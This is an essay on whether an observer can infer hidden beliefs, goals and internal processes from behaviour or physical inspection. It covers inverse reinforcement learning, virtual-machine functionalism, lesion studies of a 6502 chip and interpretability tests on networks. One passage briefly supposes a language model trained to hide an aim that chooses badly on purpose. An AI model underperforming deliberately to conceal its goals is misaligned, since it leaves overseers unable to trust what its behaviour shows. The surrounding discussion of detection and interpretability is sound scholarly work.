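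Watching the raffle buyer at both odds would settle how he values winning and losing, if the observer could measure what a ticket was worth to him each time and knew what he believed the odds were. If nobody had told him the odds had changed, he would keep buying tickets for the prize, and she might conclude that he enjoyed taking part.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, and shows by counting unknowns why choices cannot determine beliefs and desires together. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, a complete record of a person's choices gives ten numbers, the probability of one of the actions in each situation. Her beliefs about where each action leads involve 180 unknown numbers, and her rewards another 20.

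### Working out beliefs from known goals

The observer who set the thermostat's knob herself could measure the sensor's error. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They gave an agent goals and used its choices to recover its model of the environment, meaning the probability of each outcome of each action in each situation.

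They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent accepts goals from outside. A goal may require several things in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and it may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative. Finally, the agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If *δ* is 0.2, for example, it succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as a perfect agent.

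Suppose an agent knows that a stiff door opens 70 per cent of the time when pushed, and an observer wants to learn that number. She gives the agent the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent must commit to one of these alternatives, and its actions show which. She repeats this with different values of *r*.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Better choice |
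|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than *r* |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than *r* |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most *r* |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most *r* |

A perfect agent changes its choice when *r* reaches 7, so she can infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, the range would shrink to about one percentage point. She uses only the agent's choices and never has to see the door open.

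An imperfect agent may change its choice a little too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If the true probability is *P*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For the door, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 101. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, the limit rises to about 0.2, but increasing the depth to 1,001 lowers it to 0.065 again. So even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it maintains that relative success rate on long enough tasks. For rare events, though, the error can still be large relative to the probability. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 could be more than four times that probability.

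Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next moment, whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices.

They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment was very small, but the result suggests that the method can work even when agents fail at some goals.

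The theorem covers only agents that can see their environment completely and always act the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend it beyond these limits.

### Whether the two results conflict

Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing member of a family. Each method in the family works out the environment, the goal or the policy from the other two. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their own method finds the environment. Their theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the policy and the environment but not the planner that connects the policy to the goal.

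The mirror-image planner, which wants to fail at every goal and plans backwards, would make exactly the same choices as an agent that wants to succeed and plans well. The observer would get the same estimate for the door, 70 per cent, from either agent, because the theorem requires only that the agent does well at the goals she sets, whether or not it wants to.

The difficulty returns when the agent may be mistaken. Richens and colleagues' version of the theorem for such agents assumes that the agent does nearly as well as it could if its own model were true. The method then recovers that model, including its errors. Suppose an agent changes its choice at 9 instead of 7. If it is trying to achieve the goal, it thinks that the door opens about nine times in ten. But it may know the true figure and prefer alternatives in which doors open. The observer cannot tell these two cases apart, like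 somebody who can see the boiler but not the knob.

Setting the goal from outside removes this ambiguity only if the agent adopts the goal. A person asked to bet on a door may have other reasons for choosing it, such as wanting to please the experimenter, and a language model trained to hide an aim might choose badly on purpose. Many systems can't take such instructions. A thermostat accepts only a target temperature, and nobody can ask a dog to choose between seven openings and eight.

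It is also unclear whether the method recovers a belief-like state. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would pass the test just as well as an agent that stored the figure of 70 per cent and consulted it. Only the second agent would have a separate control state for the door, and telling the two apart would require inspecting their internal workings.

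### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that people's desires can be known. People often agree about when somebody is acting against his own interests, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason. An observer who starts with a few of these assumptions might be able to infer the rest.

The assumptions can narrow the candidates. An observer who knows that somebody is Boltzmann-rational can rule out the mirror image. Economists often add rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the beliefs are no longer unknown. Rawat and Rust explain that if the observer also knows how much the person discounts later rewards, and the reward for one action in every situation, she can calculate all the other rewards. They also cite a proof that observing such a person in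 two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant.

A good fit to the data does not show that the assumptions are true. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always take the logarithm of the probability of each action and call it the reward. This constructed reward reproduces the observed choices perfectly, but it generally differs from the true reward and may give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

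In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove limits on how wrong an observer's assumptions about a person can be before she infers the wrong desires. If she assumes perfect rationality, that assumption must be exactly right. If she assumes Boltzmann rationality, she can still work out what would be best for anyone who gives every action some chance and takes the best ones most often. But if she wants to rank every possible way of behaving by how good it would be for the person, her model can be wrong only about the amount of noise in the person's choices.

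Systematic failures are harder to handle. The smoker who wants to stop chooses the worse action most often, so an observer using the Boltzmann model wrongly infers that he prefers it. Skalse and Abate also found that a slight error about how actions lead to outcomes, or about how much somebody discounts the future, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. An observer who assumes rational expectations makes the first error whenever the person's beliefs are slightly wrong.

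These theorems describe what can happen in the worst case, but not how often it happens. Skalse and Abate cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors about rewards, while better models led to smaller errors. This is some evidence that a roughly correct account of human reasoning is useful.

More recent work still depends on such assumptions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which infers what the players in a game want, assumes that some of them play close to optimally. Even then, it seeks only a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour as the true one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that an inferred reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their desires if the data leave out relevant circumstances. A driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks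 it is closed might appear to dislike bridges.

The assumptions are easiest to defend when researchers can specify the reward in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which is hard to dispute in professional tennis, and they also restricted the form the beliefs could take. Few activities outside sport have a score that reflects people's goals so clearly.

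For some purposes, an observer does not need to separate beliefs from desires. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. This did not require knowing whether drivers avoided a hill because they disliked it or because they thought it would be slow. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same idea to AI systems whose models of the world are uncertain, to study which actions remain possible under all the models that fit. Similarly, an observer can predict that the raffle buyer will keep buying tickets if the price falls and the odds stay the same, without knowing whether he wants the prize or enjoys taking part.

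## A running process that affects nothing outside itself

Some software processes never affect any output, unlike a person's beliefs and desires, which others can try to infer from their effects on what the person does. Sloman and Chrisley (2003), in *Virtual machines and consciousness*, gave two examples that could run inside a larger system: a process that records statistics nobody reads, and one that plays chess against itself.

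Suppose both processes run on a mail server, a computer that receives and forwards email. One counts the messages that contain the word "invoice", but no other program ever reads the count. The other plays chess against itself, starting a new game whenever one ends. The server forwards the same messages as it would without these processes.

Someone who knew about the counter and had seen all the mail since it started could work out the total. Seeing the mail would not help them work out the chess position, because each position depends only on the one before. The position is still a control state, since it helps determine the next move, but it is unobservable, like Kalman's *x*₂ when *k* is zero.

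### States that exist side by side

Sloman and Chrisley's examples belong to their version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causes and effects, whatever the mind is made of. On this view, a toothache is roughly a state that tooth damage causes and that leads to wincing, bad temper and a call to the dentist.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a simple version of functionalism that identifies each mental state with a total state of a machine. A mental state then resembles a row in the table for Moore's four-state box, and a person is in only one at a time. A man with toothache who is worried about money is in a different state from a man with toothache and no worries, and nothing in the table shows that both have toothache. The mail server would have a separate state for every combination of mail and chess position,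 and the table would not list the game separately.

Sloman and Chrisley's virtual machine functionalism instead counts each of the coexisting states as a separate mental state, defined by its causal links to the others. Kvassay (2019), in *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness*, observes that this fits how people ordinarily think of themselves, for example as having two conflicting desires.

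The restricted form of the theory requires every state to connect, directly or through other states, to the inputs and outputs of the whole system. It therefore excludes the chess game, which connects to neither, and the invoice total, which has an input but no output. The unrestricted form doesn't have this requirement, so it includes both.

For software, the unrestricted form seems more natural. An engineer listing the processes on the server would include the chess program even though nobody could see the game. But the unrestricted form makes it harder to say where a system ends. Two customers' programs may share a rented computer without forming one system, and a chess program with no links to the mail program seems to run alongside the mail server rather than as part of it. The counter is easier to call a part, since it gets its data from the mail. Counting the chess game as well would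 require some other reason, such as a shared design or history. The same doubt would arise about a detached process in a brain.

### What an observer could detect

A detached process may still use resources that other processes need. On a computer with one processor, the programs take turns. If the server normally forwards a message in 40 milliseconds, and the chess program starts taking a fifth of the processor's time, forwarding will take 50. An observer who had timed the server beforehand would notice. If the server has spare processors, the chess program can run on one without delaying the mail. The observer may then detect nothing unless she puts a meter on the power cable, which might show extra energy use but is already a mild form of physical inspection.

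She could not tell from even an obvious delay that the process was playing chess, because a program searching for prime numbers could cause the same delay. Timing can occasionally reveal a little more. If the program takes longer over difficult positions, the delays will vary, and she could compare their pattern with the pattern from her own copy of the program, but only if she already suspected the right one.

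In *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, Guri (2025) proves that no finite machine can run a perfect hypervisor, a result related to the question of whether a hidden process must always leave some trace. A hypervisor is a program that lets one physical computer run several operating systems as guests. A perfect one would change no output and no timing, so no guest program could detect it. But a guest could start a second copy of the hypervisor, a third inside that, and so on. If each copy needs at least 16 megabytes of memory, a computer with 16 gigabytes has room for only about a thousand. After that, either the next copy fails to start or the hypervisor must do extra work to hide the shortage, and a guest program can detect either. Guri extends the argument to other software that sits between programs and hardware.

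The chess program does not sit between the mail program and the hardware, so the theorem does not directly apply to it, but the reasoning does suggest a test. A tester who could run her own programs on the server might request all its memory and find that some was missing. She would have to know how much there should be, and the test might fail if the chess program moved its data to disk whenever another program needed the space. Guri's proof shows only that some program would expose a hypervisor, not that anyone would notice it in ordinary use. Nobody knows a brain's total capacity well enough to notice that a small part is busy with something else.

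### Conclusions without reasons

A partly connected process may pass on its conclusions but not its reasons. Suppose a woman looks round a flat and feels that she shouldn't rent it, but can't say why. Some process in her has checked twenty yes-or-no features, such as damp and traffic noise, and passed on only a verdict. There are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and only two verdicts, so at least one verdict must cover more than half a million combinations. An observer could show her flats that differed in one feature at a time and find out which features changed the verdict. But if two methods of combining the features always gave the same verdict, the observer couldn't tell which one she used, however many flats she saw.

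Kvassay describes how Sloman and Chrisley's examples lead up to a process of this kind, which monitors other processes in the same mind. If it had no links to the muscles, the person could not report what it recorded. If it also changed the processes it monitored, it might affect behaviour indirectly, but its states could be too complex and change too quickly for behaviour to reflect them fully. Sloman and Chrisley suggest that such a system's experience might be partly ineffable, or impossible to put into words. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman gives the example of somebody looking at swirling rapids, who sees far more than speech or gestures could convey.

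The partly connected monitor is more relevant to human experience than the chess game is. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. In *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) propose that the word refers to whatever properties of virtual machine states cause people to talk and think about qualia. A process that never affected anyone's thoughts or speech could not be one of those causes.

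### Working back from physical traces

With good enough equipment, an inspector who opened the server could record every voltage change, including those that make up the chess game. Sloman and Chrisley say she might still be unable to decompile her records, because the search might be too large or because she might need concepts that nobody has formed yet.

A chessboard gives some idea of the size of the search. Each of its 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. If the programmer gave each of these thirteen possibilities a different four-digit binary code, there are about 3.5 trillion ways to assign the codes and about 10⁸⁹ orders in which to store the squares. Together they give more than 10¹⁰¹ ways to store a position. The inspector also doesn't know where in memory the board is, or whether the program stores a board at all. Many chess programs instead record which squares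 each kind of piece occupies.

A search can succeed even when the number of possibilities is huge. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because they know which letters are common. Similarly, an inspector who suspected that a process was playing chess could look for a group of memory cells in which most changes empty one place and fill another, as most chess moves do.

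That shortcut is available only to someone who already has the concept of chess, and measuring the voltages does not provide it. Sloman compares the study of minds to the history of electromagnetism, where scientists discovered some of the phenomena they had to explain only as they developed new theories and techniques, which also gave them the concepts to describe those phenomena. The comparison supports the claim that an inspector may lack the concepts she needs, but it also suggests that she or her successors may eventually form them.

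Some systems develop concepts that an inspector could never share. Suppose a machine learns to sort its internal states into groups that depend only on its own history. Chrisley and Sloman argue that its concept of such a group makes no sense when applied to another machine, even an exact copy with an identical history. But the inspector can still describe the state from outside, by its place in the machine's architecture, so they regard virtual machine states as public and objectively observable, though they may be very hard to find in practice.

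The inspector of a computer has another advantage, because the memory also contains the program's instructions. Chrisley and Sloman point out that a computer that is not running Firefox still holds the code that determines what will happen when somebody clicks on the Firefox icon. Reading the chess program's instructions may be easier than interpreting a record of voltages, and engineers have reconstructed the activity of software they already knew well. Brains, as far as anyone knows, contain no separate list of instructions. In both computers and brains, more than one mapping may fit all the inspector's records equally well.

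### What the designer knows

The person who wrote the chess program can conclude that a game is in progress without searching for the program or seeing any sign of the game, because she knows the instructions and knows that the server is running them. Sloman says that designers can derive theories about unobservable processes from the design in this way. If the program makes no random choices and she knows how many moves it has made, she can work out the current position by running a copy on another computer.

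Her conclusion depends on her assumption that the machine follows the design. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the processor, often delete calculations if nothing uses the results. So a programmer who writes a counter that nothing reads may be wrong to think it is running.

She could check by making the program print the total. Chrisley and Sloman note that most software engineers have had to make normally inaccessible states temporarily detectable during testing, and they warn that observing a process may alter it. Printing the total gives the calculation a use, so the compiler will keep it even if it deleted the calculation from the original program. To find out whether the original program ran the calculation, she would have to read the instructions the compiler produced for that program.

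### Is an undetectable process any use to science?

Scientists usually have good reason to ignore things that could make no difference to any observation. Sloman, who rejects the idea of zombies as senseless, compares the idea of a consciousness with no effects to the idea that the whole universe is moving left, while every instrument that could detect the motion moves left at the same speed.

The chess game differs in that its positions affect one another, it uses memory and energy, and an engineer could connect it to a screen. Chrisley and Sloman answer the objection by saying that states may be inaccessible to everyone, including the programmer, without being metaphysically mysterious or beyond scientific theory.

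Much of the objection's appeal comes from confusing a lack of present effects with a lack of possible effects. Sloman recalls that for a week or two as an undergraduate he spent most of his time lying on his back with his eyes shut, trying to prove a theorem in set theory. Somebody watching him would have learnt nothing about the proof, but could have asked him about it. People normally can't detect some of the processes that regulate their bodies, but Chrisley and Sloman point out that these processes can change and become noticeable during flu. No question or illness will connect the chess game to an output, so somebody has to alter the program, and to do that she must already know roughly where in the program the game is.

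The objection still has some force as advice to an observer who doesn't know the design. The server might contain a hidden game of chess or draughts, or neither, and her evidence doesn't favour either game. She would be sensible to leave both out of her description, though she would sometimes be wrong.

### Could evolution produce one?

Natural selection favours features that help organisms survive and reproduce. A process that affects nothing outside itself cannot do this, and in a brain it would take energy that the animal could use for something else. People might therefore accept that computers have such processes but doubt that animals do.

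Sloman explains minds by starting with capabilities that can produce useful effects, partly because this helps explain how they evolved. These capabilities need not produce those effects in every individual. He counts readiness for contingencies that may never occur as a real difference between designs. For example, an animal might never meet the predator that one of its control states would have helped it escape. Evolution can also easily account for a partly connected process if its conclusions are useful, even if the reasons for them never reach the rest of the brain.

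A process with no useful effects might arise as a by-product of a useful one. Silently rehearsing a plan is useful, and an animal that can do so might also rehearse sequences that never lead to anything. Selection would remove this extra activity only if it reduced fitness enough to matter, and if some mutation could remove it without damaging the ability to plan. Fully detached processes could therefore exist in brains, but this is not evidence that any do. They are common in computers, because programmers often forget to remove counters that are no longer used.

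## A microprocessor running video games

An inspector who had recorded every voltage in the mail server might still be unable to tell that it was playing chess. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a similar inspection on a simulated computer chip, using methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They already knew how the chip worked and wanted to find out whether the methods would lead someone who didn't to the right answer.

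### The chip and its three games

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, Atari's home games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring from the pictures. They found 3,510 transistors, which work as switches. Another 1,018 of a different kind did not show up in the photographs, so the group inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

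The wiring diagram and the rule for how a transistor switches were enough to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulator runs the original games, so physical inspection had already produced a working copy of the chip, but a copy does not by itself explain how the chip works.

An engineering student can explain the chip at several levels. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers, which each store one byte. The addition happens in an arithmetic unit, which contains adders for single binary digits. These adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this description they could recover from the data.

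Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick. The chip started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds, long enough to draw more than 250 frames. The researchers could record everything that happened in the processor during that time, and could also interfere with any transistor, which is more access than anyone has to a brain.

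### The seven analyses

Jonas and Kording studied the wiring first. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they introduced an algorithm that sorts nerve cells into types by their positions and connections, and tried it on the part of the 6502 that contains three registers. It sorted the transistors into groups an engineer would recognise. One group stored digits, two others mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires. But Jonas and Kording could name the groups only because they had the original schematics. The transistors are all physically of one type, and the grouping does not show that the processor fetches instructions and carries them out.

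Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to one part of a brain. They did this by jamming each transistor in its "on" position, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the 186 are devoted to particular games.

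Neuroscientists also look for cells tuned to some feature of the world, which fire most when that feature has a certain value. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on in the 100 time steps before each pixel of Space Invaders, and compared the count with the pixel's brightness. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording know that none of the five they show is directly involved in setting it. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If a program happened to show a bright screen while copying data and a dark one while waiting, every transistor used for copying would seem tuned to bright pixels.

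During the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, most pairs among the 64 transistors examined were almost uncorrelated, as if each switched independently. But a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. Logic gates can produce this pattern. Suppose two switches go on and off at random, and a third is on whenever exactly one of the first two is on, as in the simplest adder. Any two of the three look independent. An observer who assumed that all three were independent would expect them to be on together an eighth of the time, but they never are. Recordings from nerve cells show a similar mixture of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination overall. This pattern is evidence that the parts interact, but many different circuits would produce it.

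Averaging the activity over regions of the chip gave signals that looked surprisingly like recordings from an electrode in a brain. Different regions had different rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency in roughly the pattern that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system has organised itself into a state between order and disorder. The 6502 is not in such a state, and its rhythms are by-products of computation. For example, a program that repeats a loop every 50 steps produces a 50-step rhythm wherever the loop uses the chip, whatever the loop is for.

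Jonas and Kording used the same regional signals to calculate Granger causality, which measures whether adding one signal's past improves a prediction of another signal based on its own past. The results correctly showed that the circuits that decode instructions affect the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. But they also showed an influence between two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although those parts work independently, and missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers during Pitfall. Someone who did not know the chip could not have told which results were right. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a question session on Reddit, Kording complained that statisticians know such measures are not causal, while experimenters happily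 interpret them as if they were.

Finally, Jonas and Kording analysed all 3,510 transistors together, looking for a few underlying signals that could be added in different proportions to approximate each transistor's activity. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the chip's clock signals, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. The method had found real features of the chip, but an investigator without the 25 known signals would not have known what the six represented. The clock also runs the same way whatever the processor is computing, so finding it does not reveal how the processor adds numbers or decodes instructions.

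Jonas and Kording concluded that they had fallen well short of a satisfying understanding. This was their own judgement, since they didn't score how much of the textbook description each method recovered. It seems fair, though, because they used their knowledge of the chip to help the methods and still found no adder.

### A transistor that only one game needs

Suppose jamming a certain transistor stops the adder from carrying from the lower half of a byte to the upper half. The processor still adds 3 and 4 correctly, but when it adds 9 and 8 it gets 1 instead of 17. If Donkey Kong needs this carry before it can draw its first frame, and the other two games do not, only Donkey Kong will fail to start. But the transistor does the same job in all three games, and in any other program that adds numbers.

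Whether such a transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong depends on the choice of test. A fourth game might need the same carry, and so might Pitfall once someone plays it. Similarly, some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to make no difference may be needed later in a game, for example to update the score.

Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would be more informative if the processor were doing the same operation at every step. An experimenter could then run a program that only added, try every pair of numbers, and list the sums that came out wrong. If the wrong sums were exactly those that needed a carry from the lower half of the byte, she would have a good idea of what the transistor was for. She would be choosing her inputs to distinguish between hypotheses, as the tester of Moore's sealed box did.

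Damage to larger parts can be easier to interpret. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a thought experiment that Jonas and Kording cite, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards, and correctly concludes that a working display needs the video card. Brown asks whether she now understands how the computer works. She doesn't, but she knows enough to choose which part to replace.

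### Reading the game instead of the chip

Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the processor works. Another inspector might want to know what is happening in the game, for example how far the hero of Pitfall has run. She could not learn this from a perfect understanding of the 6502, because the chip carries out whatever instructions the game cartridge contains. She could also find the hero's position without understanding the adder.

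The game is the virtual machine here, so its states matter most for Sloman's argument. Of these states, Jonas and Kording tried to recover only the brightness of pixels. Their recordings were also not the best place to look for the others, because an Atari game keeps most of its lasting information in 128 bytes of memory outside the processor. A character's position passes through the processor's registers only when an instruction uses it.

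Reading the memory is fairly easy for someone who knows the program. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, needed to know the true state of many games to test how well neural networks represented it. They used a simulator that shows the contents of the 128 bytes at every time step. To learn what the bytes meant, they consulted source code and commented disassemblies, which are listings of a program's instructions with notes explaining what they do. They identified and checked 308 important variables across 22 games, including five for Pitfall and seven for Space Invaders. Their software reports the values of these variables for every frame.

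Suppose one byte in a game holds the character's horizontal position in pixels. If the byte contains 01010101, which is binary for 85, the character is 85 pixels from the left edge. But the programmer of another game might have split the byte in two, using the first four digits to count blocks of 15 pixels and the last four to count the pixels left over. Each half of 01010101 is 5, so the position would be 5 × 15 + 5, or 80 pixels. In a third game the same byte might count the seconds remaining. The physical state is identical in all three cases, and only the program determines which mapping is correct.

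An inspector without the notes could still make progress, because she would have only 128 bytes to search and could watch the screen at the same time. She might push the joystick to the right and see which bytes changed as the character moved. Several might, since a program could keep one copy of the position for calculating and another for drawing. To find out which one the game uses as the character's position, she could overwrite each in turn. Changing the drawing copy would make the character jump and return to its old place in the next frame, while changing the other would make it carry on from its new place.

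People produce commented disassemblies by decompiling, the task to which Sloman compared inspecting minds. The people who wrote them knew what each 6502 instruction does and could play the game, two advantages that an inspector of brains lacks. Monitoring tools that recover an operating system's states from a computer's memory rely on similar knowledge.

Much of a game's state is also visible from outside. Anand and colleagues trained networks to read the labelled variables from the screen alone. Networks trained directly on the labels averaged 0.94 out of 1 for Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, but only 0.52 for Asteroids.

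So the failure to understand the processor does not show that nobody can read the program's states. But reading them depended on information from a listing of the program, and no such listing exists for a person.

### Objections and replies

Some neuroscientists objected that no good biologist would work this way. Jonas recalled one reaction as "this paper has simply shown you are a bad experimentalist". A biologist starts with an idea of what an organ is for and designs experiments to test it, whereas Jonas and Kording applied standard tools to three games to see what they would find.

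They largely accept the criticism. They describe their use of the methods as naive, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them. They were challenging the hope that enough data and clever enough algorithms will produce understanding without a theory. In the Reddit session, Jonas said that this approach "seems doomed to failure". He added that many neuroscientists agreed with the criticism of every method except the one they used.

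This reply makes the result narrower than the paper's title suggests. Jonas and Kording show that unlimited access does not make up for a lack of hypotheses, but physical inspection could still work for investigators who have good ones. Neuroscientists have some good hypotheses, at least about the early stages of vision and hearing, where an animal's needs and the physics of light and sound suggest what the brain has to compute.

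Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison with brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves whenever they learn something. Sejnowski said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a microprocessor can run many programs on the same hardware.

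Jonas and Kording admit most of these differences but argue that many of them make the chip easier to study. It has only one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it always behaves the same way in the same circumstances. They see little reason to trust a method on the brain if it fails on the simpler chip.

This is persuasive for randomness, rewiring and size, but less so for Sejnowski's remark about software. A general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every game, which is why the 186 transistors were misleading. If part of a brain does only one job, damage to it should be easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording accept that methods such as tuning curves may suit brains better because brain areas are more specialised, though they suspect that this specialisation may be partly an illusion. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*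 adds that an engineer could describe the chip one module at a time and then use the wiring to combine the descriptions, but nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy of modules.

Artificial neural networks offer a partial test, because a network has no separate program, only its connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. When they silenced its neurons one at a time, neuron 0 seemed unimportant. But when they cut single connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, more than removing the whole neuron along with that connection. A malfunctioning part can therefore do more harm than a missing one. This matters for the 6502 because Jonas and Kording jammed its transistors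 on rather than removing them.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore silenced neurons in many combinations and calculated how much each neuron added to the score, averaged over the combinations. Neuron 0 was the most important by this measure. Single lesions can therefore mislead even when there is no separate software, and a better-designed experiment can correct the error. But the measure only ranks the parts by importance, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's inner workings to find out what neuron 0 did.

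The same approach would probably not work on the 6502. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stops every game, and only about three in a thousand random sets of ten transistors would include none of those 1,560. Jamming nearly any set of ten would therefore produce a blank screen, unless one fault happened to cancel another.

### Recent tests on networks of known design

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now do this regularly, and they need to, because most networks have no design to check an explanation against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

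One solution is to start with a program and train a network to carry it out in the same internal steps. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for methods that look for circuits inside networks, includes such a network, whose task is to predict a sentence's indirect object, such as the name of the person who receives a gift. Because the correct circuit is known, researchers can count how many of the connections a method picks out belong to it, and how many of the circuit's connections the method misses.

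Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested something closer to the hypothesis-led work that critics had asked for. They used 84 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each trained to run a simple known program. One program reports, after each symbol, what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, x, x, it gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. One part of the network marks each x, and a later part averages the marks.

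A language model had to work out what each part did. It examined the part's activity, proposed a hypothesis, wrote code to test it by changing the activity, and tried again if the test refuted it. It then sorted the parts into five broad roles. The best of four models chose the right role for 79 per cent of parts, compared with 44 per cent for always guessing the most common role. Another model correctly described the overall task of 83 per cent of the networks. The models were much worse at explaining exactly what each part did, scoring from 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 meant that every description was correct.

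This is a better result than Jonas and Kording's, but the problem was also much easier. Each network did only one task and had about two parts that mattered, which Khan and colleagues identified for the models in advance. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. The models failed more often afterwards, because their tests were incomplete, their code did not run or they never settled the question. Jonas and Kording had expected that the right hypothesis about a structure would be reasonably easy to test.

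Even a network built from a known program may not follow it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 such networks to an existing collection. One program took too long to compile, and the researchers rejected 21 networks that did not reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. Without this check, a method could have been marked down for failing to find a program that the network was not running.

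## An operating system read from outside its virtual machine

An inspector who has notes on an Atari game can find its hero in 128 bytes of memory. Security engineers do something similar with whole operating systems, in computers with billions of bytes of memory. They can inspect an operating system from outside because many now run as guests of a hypervisor, a program that lets one physical computer act as several.

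Engineers call each of these imitation computers a virtual machine, though the computer scientist Godmar Back warns in *Virtualization* that the term is ill-defined even among engineers. It can also mean an abstract specification for a computing device. Sloman uses the term more broadly, to cover the imitation computer, the operating system that runs on it, and a word processor that runs on the operating system, although a word processor does not imitate a computer.

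The hypervisor controls the real hardware, so it can read and change all of a guest's memory and registers. In *Dynamic and Transparent Analysis of Commodity Production Systems*, Fattori, Paleari and colleagues (2010) placed a hypervisor underneath a copy of Windows XP that was already running. Windows kept running as a guest, without a restart or any change to its kernel.

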